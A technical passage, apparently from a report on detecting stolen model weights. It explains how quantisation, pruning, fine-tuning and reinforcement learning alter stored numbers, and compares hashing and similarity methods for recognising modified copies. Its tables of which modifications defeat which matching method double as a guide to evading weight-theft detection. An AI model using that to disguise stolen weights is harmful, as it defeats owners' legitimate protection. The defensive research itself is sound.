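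These changes would overcome the limits of the products, but a run would still match only if all 16 weights were exactly the same. Schleimer and colleagues thought exact matching suited discrete data such as text and program code, where copying usually leaves whole passages intact. They considered images, audio and video harder, because two copies that look or sound alike can have completely different bits. Weights are more like images in this respect, because quantising a model can change nearly every stored number. A larger index would not restore the lost matches.

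## What quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning do to the stored numbers

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by thousands of weights and adds up the products. When every weight is slightly off, some errors raise the total and others lower it, so they largely cancel. Two files can therefore share almost no stored values and still produce nearly the same answers.

Other changes leave most of the values intact. Four weights from one row of a matrix, 0.031, −0.012, 0.007 and −0.028, show the difference.

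### Converting between number formats

A weight's bytes can change while its value stays the same. The table shows the four weights in hexadecimal, as stored in BF16 and two other common formats, FP32 and FP16. FP32 has 32 bits. FP16 has 16 bits, like BF16, but a shorter exponent and a longer mantissa.

| Weight | Nearest BF16 value | BF16 | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.031006 | 3CFE | 3CFE0000 | 27F0 |
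| −0.012 | −0.012024 | BC45 | BC450000 | A228 |
| 0.007 | 0.006989 | 3BE5 | 3BE50000 | 1F28 |
| −0.028 | −0.027954 | BCE5 | BCE50000 | A728 |

FP32 is BF16 with 16 extra mantissa bits. Converting weights from BF16 to FP32 fills those bits with zeros, so every weight keeps its exact value, and removing the zeros restores the original bytes.

FP16 arranges the bits differently from BF16, but it can exactly represent every BF16 value with a magnitude between about 0.0000076 and 65,000. Wang and colleagues found that the weights of common open models have a standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.02, about 0.03 percent of the weights would be too small to convert exactly. The model is practically the same in all three formats, and a scanner that converted everything to BF16 before comparing would recover nearly all the matches.

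Converting from FP32 to BF16 discards half of the bits, but it gives the same result every time if the software rounds to the nearest value. Cutting off the extra bits instead of rounding would produce a different last bit for about half of the weights.

### Quantisation by simple rounding

Four-bit quantisation leaves 15 or 16 possible values for each weight. In the simplest method, the software picks a scale so that the largest weight in a group becomes 7, then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer. The scale for the four example weights is 0.031/7, or about 0.00443.

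| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Decoded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.0310 |
| −0.012 | −2.71 | −3 | −0.0133 |
| 0.007 | 1.58 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| −0.028 | −6.32 | −6 | −0.0266 |

The four integers fit into 2 bytes, compared with 8 for the BF16 weights, and none of the original bytes remain. The third weight is now 27 percent too large. But if the inputs to this row are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the output rises by only 2 percent, from 0.078 to 0.0797.

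Converting the integers back to BF16 does not restore most of the original values. In this example, only 0.031 returns to its original value, because it set the scale. A larger group also has one weight that sets the scale, and a few others match because they lie very close to a multiple of it. In a group of 128 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, about 1 percent would match, far too few for a run of 16 to survive.

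Simple rounding helps the defender in one way, because its output depends only on the weights and the settings. Anyone who quantises the same model with the same settings gets the same integers, so the owner can make the quantised version in advance and index it like any other file. The settings that must match include the number of bits, the group size and whether the integers are centred on zero. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes groups of 128 weights as standard for two popular methods, so the owner could start with the most common combinations.

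### Quantisation with calibration data

Rounding each weight separately ignores how the errors add up in the output. Most quantisation methods therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. According to *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025), these methods use the data to find values that reduce the rounding error. GPTQ and AWQ are two of the best known.

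GPTQ works through a matrix one column at a time. *QDA* (2026) explains that after rounding a column, GPTQ adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error. The right adjustment depends on which inputs tend to occur together, which GPTQ estimates from the calibration text.

Suppose that in this text the third input to the example row is always the negative of the second. The output then depends on the second weight minus the third, which is −0.012 − 0.007 = −0.019. Rounding the second weight to −0.0133 makes this difference 0.0013 too low, so GPTQ lowers the third weight from 0.007 to 0.0057 to compensate. The third weight then rounds to 1 instead of 2, and the stored integers become 7, −3, 1 and −6. If the two inputs were always equal instead, GPTQ would raise the third weight to 0.0083, which rounds to 2, so the same model and settings would produce a different file.

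AWQ protects the weights that meet large inputs by scaling them up before rounding. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scaling factor for input channel j as

s_j = mean(|X_j|)^α / mean(|W_j|)^(1 − α),

where X_j stands for the channel's inputs during calibration and W_j for its weights. The software tries several values of α and keeps the one with the smallest output error. Since X_j comes from the sample text, different text gives different factors and therefore different stored weights.

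Measurements of finished models confirm this. *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (2026) reports AWQ results for Qwen2.5-7B with 16, 32, 64 and 128 calibration samples. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.09, 8.21, 8.01 and 8.16 respectively. The models performed almost equally well, but their scores would not differ if their stored numbers were identical.

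An owner could reproduce a calibrated copy only with the same calibration text, and no single text is standard. *QDA* names generic text as the default but adds that text written by the model itself can work better. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* used 128 passages of the model's own mathematical reasoning, and *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared text in one language with text in several. Whoever quantises a stolen model can use any text, so an owner can realistically index in advance only the calibrated versions it made itself.

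Models keep most of their ability at 4 bits. In *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026), the 16-bit version of LLaMA-2-13B scored 55.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With AWQ at 4 bits it scored between 53.5 and 54.6, or 97 to 99 percent of the original, depending on how the calibration text was chosen. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

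### Small updates that BF16 cannot store

Fine-tuning changes weights in many small steps, and a weight stored in BF16 stays the same if a step is too small. Near 0.031, for example, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if a training step adds 0.00001, the result is rounded back to the old value.

The threshold is half the distance to the next BF16 value. This is always between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, so large weights need larger updates than small ones (Shiromani, 2026, *What a Weight Update Buys*).

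The training software determines what happens to the lost update. Standard practice is to keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, called the master copy, and to make the BF16 weights from it after each step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that the master copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change the BF16 value. The weight at 0.031 changes after seven updates of 0.00001 in the same direction.

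Without a master copy, each small update is lost for good. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way at three learning rates, which set the size of each step. The share of weights that never changed was 99 percent at the lowest rate, about 90 percent at the middle rate, and 36 to 46 percent at the highest. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. A copy fine-tuned this way may match the original more closely than its owner would expect, because much of the training had no effect.

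### Full fine-tuning, frozen layers and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, trains a model to imitate example answers. If it updates all the weights and uses a master copy, it changes almost every stored value. Shiromani compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, made by supervised fine-tuning with their starting points and found that about 1 percent of the BF16 values were unchanged.

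One exception is part of the vocabulary table, which holds a row of weights for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. When Shiromani fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, about 4 percent of the weights did not change even in FP32, because they belonged to vocabulary rows that the training never used. Unlike scattered unchanged weights, unused rows keep all their values in order, so they can still produce exact matches.

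Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but usually only slightly. Wang and colleagues found that BF16 models differ from their fine-tuned versions mostly in the lower mantissa bits, and that the sign almost never flips. This helps methods that measure how close two sets of weights are, but not methods that compare hashes.

Developers can also freeze some layers during training, so the tensors in those layers stay identical bit for bit. If a model has 80 layers of equal size and a developer trains only the last eight, about 90 percent of the weights don't change.

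An adapter goes further and leaves the whole original untouched. The most common type, LoRA, trains two thin matrices A and B for each large matrix W, and the model then uses

W′ = W + BA.

For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W, A might have 16 rows and B 16 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as W. Developers often save A and B in a separate file, which contains none of the base weights and so cannot match any of them. Anyone who wants to run a stolen model with an adapter still needs a copy of W, and that copy can be unmodified.

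Such files are common but tiny. In a random sample of 1,742 model repositories on Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues found 388 that contained adapters, and the adapters took up 0.09 percent of the storage. If a developer instead adds BA to W and saves the sum, the adapted matrices change throughout, much as they would in full fine-tuning.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces its own answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. RL appears to leave many of a model's weights unchanged, which matters because developers use it heavily to improve reasoning.

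*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it changed only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

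These figures need some correction because the comparison treated two BF16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights near 0.031, this tolerance makes no difference because the smallest possible change is twelve times larger. But below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the test can miss a real change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the fixed tolerance unreliable and counted weights as unchanged only if their bits were identical. By that measure, 36 to 92 percent of the weights in their models were unchanged after RL.

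The table compares the results with Shiromani's, which also require identical bits. It separately lists preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, often with a method called DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues counted preference training as RL.

| Training | Mukherjee and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Shiromani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6–15% unchanged | 0.6–18.8% | about 1% |
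| Preference training | 77–96% | – | 26–79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69–86% | 36–92% | 53–79% |

The ranges differ mainly because the studies looked at different models. Two of the studies included the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. Mukherjee and colleagues found 81 percent of its weights unchanged and Shiromani found 76 percent, so the tolerance probably accounts for only about five percentage points of the difference. RL changed a minority of weights in most of the models, but two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model that had especially long RL training kept only 36 and 38 percent of their weights unchanged.

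### Why so many weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that RL needs few weight changes because the model learns from answers close to those it would give anyway. Later experiments suggested that BF16 rounding also helps keep weights unchanged. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in FP32 for *RL's Razor*, the models performed equally well, but no weights stayed unchanged.

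Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect in five models. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights received a training signal, but about 99 percent of the BF16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model with 30 billion weights. A single round of updates changed 99.5 percent of the values in FP32, but only 2.4 percent in FP16, 0.6 percent in BF16 and 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that for Qwen3-8B, only 1.27 percent of the weights that changed in FP32 also changed in BF16.

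Over hundreds of steps, these small shares add up to the much larger ones in the table. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked models during training and found that the number of unchanged weights gradually fell. This number falls more slowly than it would if each step changed a random selection of weights, because training often changes the same weights again. By the tenth round, roughly three quarters of the values that changed in Hu and colleagues' model had changed before.

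Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL versions of one model, each trained on different data, and found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. The changes also formed bands along certain rows or columns. They concluded that the original model influences which weights RL changes most, while rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a related explanation: many weights have little influence on the answers the model is likely to give, so they receive only weak training signals.

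These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that the share of weights that change depends on training choices. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had stayed the same now changed. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual update rule, AdamW, with a simpler one, SGD. This reduced the share of changed weights in Qwen3-8B from about 9 percent to 0.01 percent, with similar test scores. The defender therefore cannot assume any particular figure for a copy that somebody else has trained.

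Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread across nearly all the matrices, and Hu and colleagues found that only 5 to 6 percent of tensors were completely unchanged after a round of updates. A hash of a whole tensor would therefore usually fail to match, even with more than 99 percent of the weights intact.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning improved performance on a new task while scores on older tasks stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well on the new task but lowered scores on the older ones, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

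### Pruning

The effect of pruning depends on how it removes weights. The simplest method sets the least important ones to zero. Applied to the two smallest weights in the example row, it gives 0.031, 0, 0 and −0.028. The other two weights keep their values and positions, so pruning half of a model this way leaves the other half intact. But the zeros interrupt the runs that an exact match needs. If the zeros fall at random, a run of 16 weights has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of surviving.

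Some methods then adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, much as GPTQ does. If the first two inputs in the example always rise and fall together, the software can make up for the lost −0.012 by lowering 0.031 to 0.019. Every remaining weight in a row can change this way, which may leave almost no values identical to the originals. Further training after pruning has a similar effect.

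Structured pruning, the removal of whole rows, columns or layers, moves later weights to new positions. If the software makes no other adjustments, the remaining values are still identical, but how well they match depends on what is missing:

- Without some of its layers, a model still has every tensor of the remaining layers in full, although their names may change because the software renumbers them.
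- Without some of its rows, a matrix still has the other rows in full, since files normally store a matrix row by row.
- Without some of its columns, a matrix has a gap in every row. If every fourth column is missing, no more than three original neighbours remain together. If the missing columns form one block, long runs survive on either side.

A method that compares weights by position would fail in all three cases unless it first worked out which parts correspond.

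Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that pruning, fine-tuning and quantisation can each preserve a model's main capabilities, but warn that structured pruning can substantially alter the features some methods use to recognise a model's weights. How much ability a pruned model loses depends on how much is removed and whether more training follows, so no single percentage describes the loss from pruning in general.

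### Quantising a fine-tuned copy

A copy may go through several of these changes, and engineers often fine-tune a model and then quantise it. The owner may still find matches by quantising the original in the same way and comparing the integers. Some values that fine-tuning changed can then match again, because coarse rounding hides small differences. Hu and colleagues' results show this effect, with about one-ninth as many changed values in the 8-bit format as in BF16.

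The effect should be considerable at 4 bits. In a group of 128 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 0.39 standard deviations. Changing a weight alters its stored 4-bit value only if the weight crosses a rounding boundary, and the chance of that is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap.

Shiromani measured how far training moved the weights as a whole, relative to their overall size. RL and preference training moved them by around 0.1 percent. If the changes are spread evenly, a typical weight moves by 0.0008 standard deviations, which would alter about 0.2 percent of the 4-bit integers. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B moved the weights by about 15 percent, which would alter roughly 30 percent of the integers. The other 70 percent would still match, even though about 99 percent of the BF16 values had changed.

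This estimate applies only to simple rounding with the same settings. With GPTQ, a small change in one weight can affect how the software adjusts and rounds the weights after it, so fewer of the integers would match.

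## Hashing weights in pieces: the strongest form of exact matching

Many modified copies still contain exact, bit-for-bit parts of the original, such as frozen layers or weights that reinforcement learning did not change. Piecewise hashing looks for these parts. The owner divides each weight file into pieces and indexes a hash of every piece. The scanner divides and hashes any file it inspects in the same way, then checks the hashes against the index. A single matching piece can be enough for an alert.

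Most of the software for hashing weights in pieces already exists. Companies that host models use it for deduplication, or storing identical data only once. Researchers have measured duplicate data in thousands of public models, and their results are the best available evidence of how often parts of a model stay unchanged when the model is modified.

### Chunks with edges set by the data

If you cut a file every 65,536 bytes, adding 20 bytes of metadata at the start shifts all the weights by 20 bytes, so every chunk changes and no hash matches. Content-defined chunking avoids this problem by using the data to decide where to cut.

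Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) gives the example of a file that contains the word "transformers" three times in a row. The software cuts after each "mers", which gives three identical chunks. If someone inserts "super" before the last word, the last chunk becomes "supertransformers" and the other two still match.

Real systems make the cuts with a rolling hash, a value that the software updates at every byte. Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* starts with h = 0 and computes, for each byte b,

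h ← 2h + T[b],

keeping only the lowest 64 bits. T is a fixed table of 256 random-looking numbers. Each doubling moves the older contributions one bit to the left, so a byte stops affecting h after 64 steps. The chunk ends when the top 16 bits of h are all zero. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536 at each byte, so chunks average about 64 KB, or 32,768 BF16 weights. The software also enforces a minimum of 8 KB and a maximum of 128 KB. It then computes a cryptographic hash of each chunk.

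Since h depends only on the last 64 bytes, the cuts soon return to their old places after an edit. Changing the metadata affects only the first few chunks, and dividing the tensors among different shards affects only those at the tensors' edges. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix fills about 2,000 chunks, and nearly all of them would still match.

### One hash per tensor

Weight files are also divided into tensors, so a scanner can read the header, find where each tensor begins and ends, and hash each one separately. llama.cpp's hashing tool already does this for GGUF files and can check the results against a saved list. To detect copies, the scanner should hash only the weights, not the tensor's name, so that a renamed tensor still matches. It should also convert FP32 weights to BF16 before hashing them.

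The boundaries between tensors can change too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeMo-DCR* that software that runs models may split, fuse, pad or transpose tensors as it loads them. For example, the popular program vLLM fuses the query, key and value matrices of attention into one. A file saved in that form would contain the same weights in different tensors, so the hashes of those tensors would not match the originals.

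Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem when they sent updated weights from the computers that train a model to the computers that run it. They identified each change by its position in the model's standard Hugging Face layout, because the software on both sides can convert to and from that layout. A scanner could likewise convert files to the standard layout before hashing them. In the two models that Jiang and colleagues examined, fixed rules could translate the positions of over 96 percent of the weight data from the training layout to the standard one.

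Within a tensor, the hash is as fragile as a whole-file hash. Changing one of a matrix's 67 million weights breaks the match.

### How much data public models share

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a random sample of 1,742 models from Hugging Face, 20.16 TB in total. They also tested layer hashing, which computes one hash for all the tensors in a layer.

| Piece | Duplicate data found | Different hashes | Speed |
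|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 12.1% | 221.8 million | 52 MB/s |
| Tensor | 11.1% | 452,109 | 1,350 MB/s |
| Layer | 7.5% | 63,878 | 1,290 MB/s |
| File | 3.8% | 5,683 | 6,503 MB/s |

Tensor hashing found almost as much as chunking with about 1/490 as many hashes. It was also 26 times faster, because chunking has to update the rolling hash at every byte to find where each chunk ends. At these speeds, a 2 TB model would take nearly 11 hours to scan by chunk and 25 minutes by tensor.

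Both methods have since become much faster. In *ZipLLM*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,048 models with a larger server and reached 2,560 MB/s for chunks and 39,690 MB/s for tensors. At those speeds, a 2 TB model would take 13 minutes by chunk or just under a minute by tensor, if the storage could deliver the data that quickly.

Chunking had a bigger advantage in the larger sample, where it found 14.8 percent duplicate data, compared with 8.3 percent for whole-tensor hashing. The vocabulary table probably explains some of the difference. Developers often add entries to it when they fine-tune a model, which changes the hash of the whole tensor. Most of the old rows may stay the same, so many chunks can still match.

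In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) hashed 961,509 tensors from 2,890 models and found that 23 percent were exact duplicates. These made up 10.6 percent of the data, so the average duplicate was less than half the size of the average tensor. The sample was a reconstruction of the one in *ZipLLM*, so the result is not independent confirmation.

Hugging Face originally hoped for more, reporting in 2024 that chunking could remove 30 to 85 percent of the data in some fine-tuned models and training checkpoints. It reasoned that fine-tuning changes only some of the weights. That is often true of reinforcement learning, but full supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them.

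### From duplicate data to detection

An 11 percent share of duplicate data does not mean that tensor hashing would detect 11 percent of copies. Suppose a collection contains an original model and ten copies, each with 100 tensors of equal size. If every copy keeps just one original tensor, only 0.9 percent of the collection is duplicate data, yet the owner can detect all ten copies. If one copy is untouched and every tensor in the other nine has changed, the duplicate share rises to 9.1 percent, but the owner detects only one copy.

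A more direct test is to compare a model with its modified version, tensor by tensor. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) did this for the raw and instruction-following versions of two open models. None of the 291 tensors in Llama-3.1-8B were identical, and 2 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B were. Both were small vectors of biases, the numbers a layer adds to its results.

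Those two vectors save almost no storage, but they could be enough to identify the copy. Even the smallest bias vectors in Qwen2.5-7B contain 512 numbers. If those numbers vary as much as ordinary weights, two unrelated models would almost never share such a vector by chance. Tensor hashing would therefore detect the Qwen copy and miss the Llama copy, although both are ordinary fine-tuned versions.

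Small tensors may be more likely to survive reinforcement learning unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left nearly 100 percent of the normalisation parameters unchanged. These parameters, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, form short vectors. A whole vector's chance of surviving depends on how close that share is to 100 percent. If each of 8,192 parameters has a 99.99 percent chance of staying the same, the vector has a 44 percent chance of surviving. At 99.9 percent, its chance falls to about 1 in 3,600.

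As with short runs, a match on a tensor that also occurs in a public model is not evidence of theft. The owner should leave such tensors out of the index, along with any that are too simple to identify a model, such as a vector of ones. Lan and colleagues needed 12 MB for the hashes of 741,689 different tensors, so a list of public tensors takes up little space.

Hashing a tensor in chunks can match the parts that training left unchanged. Hugging Face's *Visualizing XLM-RoBERTa Finetune Dedupe* shows about 17 percent duplicate data across models fine-tuned from XLM-RoBERTa large. The base model covers 100 languages and has nearly half of its weights in its vocabulary table, so training on Dutch or German text leaves many rows unused, which may explain some of the overlap. Many of the repositories also contain the same model in several file formats, which could account for part of the 17 percent.

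### Choosing the block length

A 64 KB chunk is useful for storage but far too long for detecting scattered changes. If training changes a share p of the weights, and each weight changes independently of the others, a block of n weights survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows how quickly this falls as blocks get longer.

| Weights per block | 1% changed | 5% changed | 20% changed | 50% changed |
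|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 66% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 85% | 44% | 2.8% | 0.0015% |
| 64 | 53% | 3.8% | 0.00006% | practically none |
| 32,768 (64 KB) | practically none | practically none | practically none | practically none |

If 5 percent of the weights are changed, a 64 KB chunk has about a 1 in 10⁷³⁰ chance of staying unchanged. A 2 TB model has about 30 million chunks, so the owner could expect at least one to stay unchanged only if fewer than about 1 in 1,900 weights had changed.

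Blocks of sixteen weights work much better, and they are still distinctive enough to avoid accidental matches. A trillion-weight model contains 62.5 billion such blocks. If 20 percent of the weights change, only 2.8 percent of the blocks survive, which still leaves 1.8 billion matches. If half of the weights change, about 950,000 blocks survive. The expected number of surviving blocks drops below one only when about 79 percent of the weights have changed.

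Reinforcement learning usually stays within this limit. In the most heavily changed model that Zhu and colleagues examined, about 64 percent of the weights were different. That model had about 1.5 billion weights, so the formula predicts only seven matching blocks. A trillion-weight model with the same share of changes would keep around 5,000. Full supervised fine-tuning is well outside the limit. If 99 percent of the weights change, the chance that a given block stays unchanged is 1 in 10³².

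In practice, changes cluster and are not independent. In the query, key and value matrices, Zhu and colleagues found bands of changes that ran mostly along the rows. This clustering helps the defender because it leaves other parts of the matrix with fewer changes. Suppose 38 percent of the weights change in half of the rows and 2 percent in the other half. The average is still 20 percent, but 36 percent of the 16-weight blocks survive, compared with 2.8 percent if the changes were spread evenly.

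Even supervised fine-tuning can leave some blocks in the vocabulary table intact. The unused rows in Shiromani's fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B hold roughly 300 million weights, or 19 million blocks. But an owner can't count on this, because some training setups use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Short blocks are also more likely to match after a change of number format. Converting weights to FP16 and back alters the 0.03 percent that are too small for FP16. Nearly every large tensor contains at least one of these weights, so its hash no longer matches. Only about one in 18,000 of the 64 KB chunks still matches, compared with 99.5 percent of the 16-weight blocks.

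Another advantage is that the owner does not have to index every checkpoint saved during training. Jiang and colleagues measured six open models during reinforcement learning and found that only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the BF16 weights changed per step. Two checkpoints five steps apart would therefore differ in at most 6 percent of their weights, and at least 37 percent of their blocks should match if the changes are independent.

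### Index size and sampling

Shorter blocks need a larger index. These are approximate sizes for a trillion BF16 weights, with 16 bytes for each hash:

| Piece | Number of hashes | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 50,000 | under 1 MB |
| 64 KB chunk | 30 million | 0.5 GB |
| 16-weight block | 62.5 billion | 1 TB |
| 16-weight block, 1 in 1,024 sampled | 61 million | 1 GB |

A full index of 16-weight blocks would be half the size of the model. Hugging Face ran into the same problem at a larger scale. Its *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) estimates that Hugging Face's 45 petabytes of data would produce 690 billion chunks, too many to track one by one, so the company indexes only about 0.1 percent of them globally.

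According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, the software looks up a chunk in the global index only if it is the first in its file or if part of its hash, read as a number, is divisible by 1,024. The divisibility test depends only on the chunk's contents, so two computers with the same chunk always get the same result. The system protects the hashes it sends out with a secret key so that users can recognise only chunks they already have.

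The divisibility rule handles scattered changes better than winnowing does. In winnowing, a change to a neighbouring weight can alter which hash the software selects. Under the divisibility rule, an unchanged sampled block always produces a match, even if the weights around it change.

Sampling reduces the number of matches in proportion, but often leaves more than enough. If 20 percent of the weights change, a sampled index of a trillion-weight model still produces about 1.7 million matches, or about 115 per 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. If 50 percent change, it produces about 900 for the whole model. At 70 percent, the expected number falls below one, while the full index would still produce about 270. The owner could use the sampled index for routine searches and the full one to examine a suspicious file.

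Blocks begin at every sixteenth weight of a tensor, so removing a few columns from a matrix would shift the later weights out of alignment with the original blocks. The scanner can handle this by hashing the 16 weights that start at each position in the suspect file. This takes up to 16 times as many hashes, but the index stays the same size.

### Indexing quantised versions in advance

None of these methods can match 4-bit weights against an index of BF16 weights, so the owner also needs to index quantised versions. The most important are the ones it made itself, because these are the files on the servers that run the model for customers, and their smaller size makes them easier to steal. Piecewise hashes would recognise an exact copy of these weights even if someone had changed the files' metadata or divided the weights into different shards.

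The owner can also hash in advance the versions that others might make by simple rounding. Five bit widths, three group sizes and a choice of whether to centre the integers on zero give 30 combinations. The owner needs to store only the hashes, and the tensor hashes for all 30 versions would fit in about 30 MB. File formats pack the integers differently, so the scanner would have to unpack them into a standard order before hashing.

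This does not cover versions made with calibration data, except those that the owner made or can reproduce exactly. But parts of a calibrated copy may still match the BF16 index, because many quantisation tools leave the vocabulary table or the normalisation vectors in 16 or 32 bits. AWQ is a partial exception, because the software often builds its scaling factors into the normalisation vectors, which changes them.

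Quantised versions of the same model can have a lot of data in common. In Hugging Face's storage tests, chunking reduced one user's collection of 29 quantised versions of Google's gemma-2-9b-it from 191 GB to 97 GB. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 93 GB by removing either duplicate chunks or duplicate tensors. Since tensor hashing did as well as chunking, most of the overlap must consist of whole tensors that are identical in several versions. This is plausible because many quantisation recipes use different bit widths for different tensors, and two recipes can treat the same tensor in the same way.

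The saving reflects overlap among the 29 versions. This suggests that an index of some versions could partly cover others from the same source, even when no complete file matches. The saving doesn't mean that half of a quantised model would match its BF16 original.

Rounding could also help detect unquantised fine-tuned copies. The scanner would round the suspect file's weights to 4 bits, using scales stored with the index, and hash blocks of 40 integers, because shorter blocks of 4-bit values would not be distinctive enough. In the earlier estimate for Olmo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning changed about 30 percent of the 4-bit integers. At that rate, a block of 40 would stay unchanged with probability 0.7⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.6 million. About 110 blocks would still match in a 7-billion-weight model and 16,000 in a trillion-weight one, while hashing blocks of 16 BF16 weights would find almost nothing.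 These figures assume that changes are independent and similar in size throughout the model, so an owner would need to test the method on its own fine-tuned models before relying on it.

### Exact methods and common modifications

The table shows which parts of a modified copy each method should match if the scanner can read the whole file, convert number formats and recognise the standard layout. The last column uses a full index of 16-weight blocks, without rounding the suspect file to 4 bits.

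| Modification | Whole file | 64 KB chunks | Tensors | 16-weight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | All | All |
| Edited metadata or different shards | Few or none | Nearly all | All | All |
| Conversion to FP16 | None | Very few | Mainly small ones | Over 99% |
| Adapter in a separate file | All original files | All original weights | All original weights | All original weights |
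| Fine-tuning with frozen layers | A few shards at most | Frozen layers | Frozen layers | Frozen layers |
| Reinforcement learning, 20% of weights changed | None | Practically none | A few small ones at most | 2.8% or more |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | None | Few or none | A few small ones at most | Unused vocabulary rows at most |
| Half of the weights set to zero, rest unchanged | None | Unpruned tensors | Unpruned tensors | About 0.0015%, plus unpruned tensors |
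| Whole layers removed | A few shards at most | Remaining layers | Remaining layers | Remaining layers |
| Scattered rows removed | None | Long intact stretches | Unpruned tensors | Remaining rows |
| Quantisation, same version in the index | All, if the files are identical | Nearly all | All | All, with longer blocks |
| Quantisation, version not in the index | None | Tensors left unquantised | Tensors left unquantised | Tensors left unquantised |

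## Matching by similarity instead of equality

Full supervised fine-tuning and quantisation with unknown calibration text both change almost every stored weight. Exact matching finds little or nothing in copies altered this way, even though most of their weights are still close to the original values. A similarity fingerprint uses that closeness. It summarises a model's numbers, and software compares two summaries to get a score that falls gradually as the models become less alike.

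Two hashes either match or don't, but a similarity score has to be interpreted. The owner must choose a threshold and treat every model that scores above it as related to the original. To choose it sensibly, the owner needs a background distribution, meaning the scores that unrelated models get in the same comparison. Some unrelated models may still score above the threshold (false positives), and some real copies may score below it (false negatives). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the owner also has to decide what error rates are acceptable. If 1 percent of unrelated models score above the threshold, a scan of 10,000 unrelated weight files produces about 100 false positives.

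### Cosine similarity

The most direct test compares the weights themselves. If a and b are the weights of two models, listed in the same order, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, around 0 if the lists are unrelated, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other.

Rounding the four example weights, 0.031, −0.012, 0.007 and −0.028, to 4 bits gives 0.0310, −0.0133, 0.0089 and −0.0266. The sum of the products is 0.001926 and the denominator is 0.001930, so the cosine is about 0.998. Rounding changes three of the four values, one of them by 27 percent, but barely lowers the score.

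Four weights are far too few to prove anything, though. If two models are unrelated and their weights average about zero, the cosine of n weights varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. That is 0.5 for four weights but only 0.00012 for the 67 million weights of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. For a whole matrix, even a cosine of 0.1 would be far too large to be due to chance.

If a modification changes the weights by a fraction r of their overall size, in a direction unrelated to the weights themselves, the cosine becomes

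1/√(1 + r²).

The table applies this formula to Shiromani's measurements of how far training moves the weights, and to the rounding error of 4-bit quantisation in groups of 128 weights. The pruning estimate assumes that the weights have a bell-shaped distribution, in which the half closest to zero contributes 7 percent of the sum of squares.

| Modification | Estimated cosine | BF16 values unchanged |
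|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9999995 | 53–79% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B | 0.989 | about 1% |
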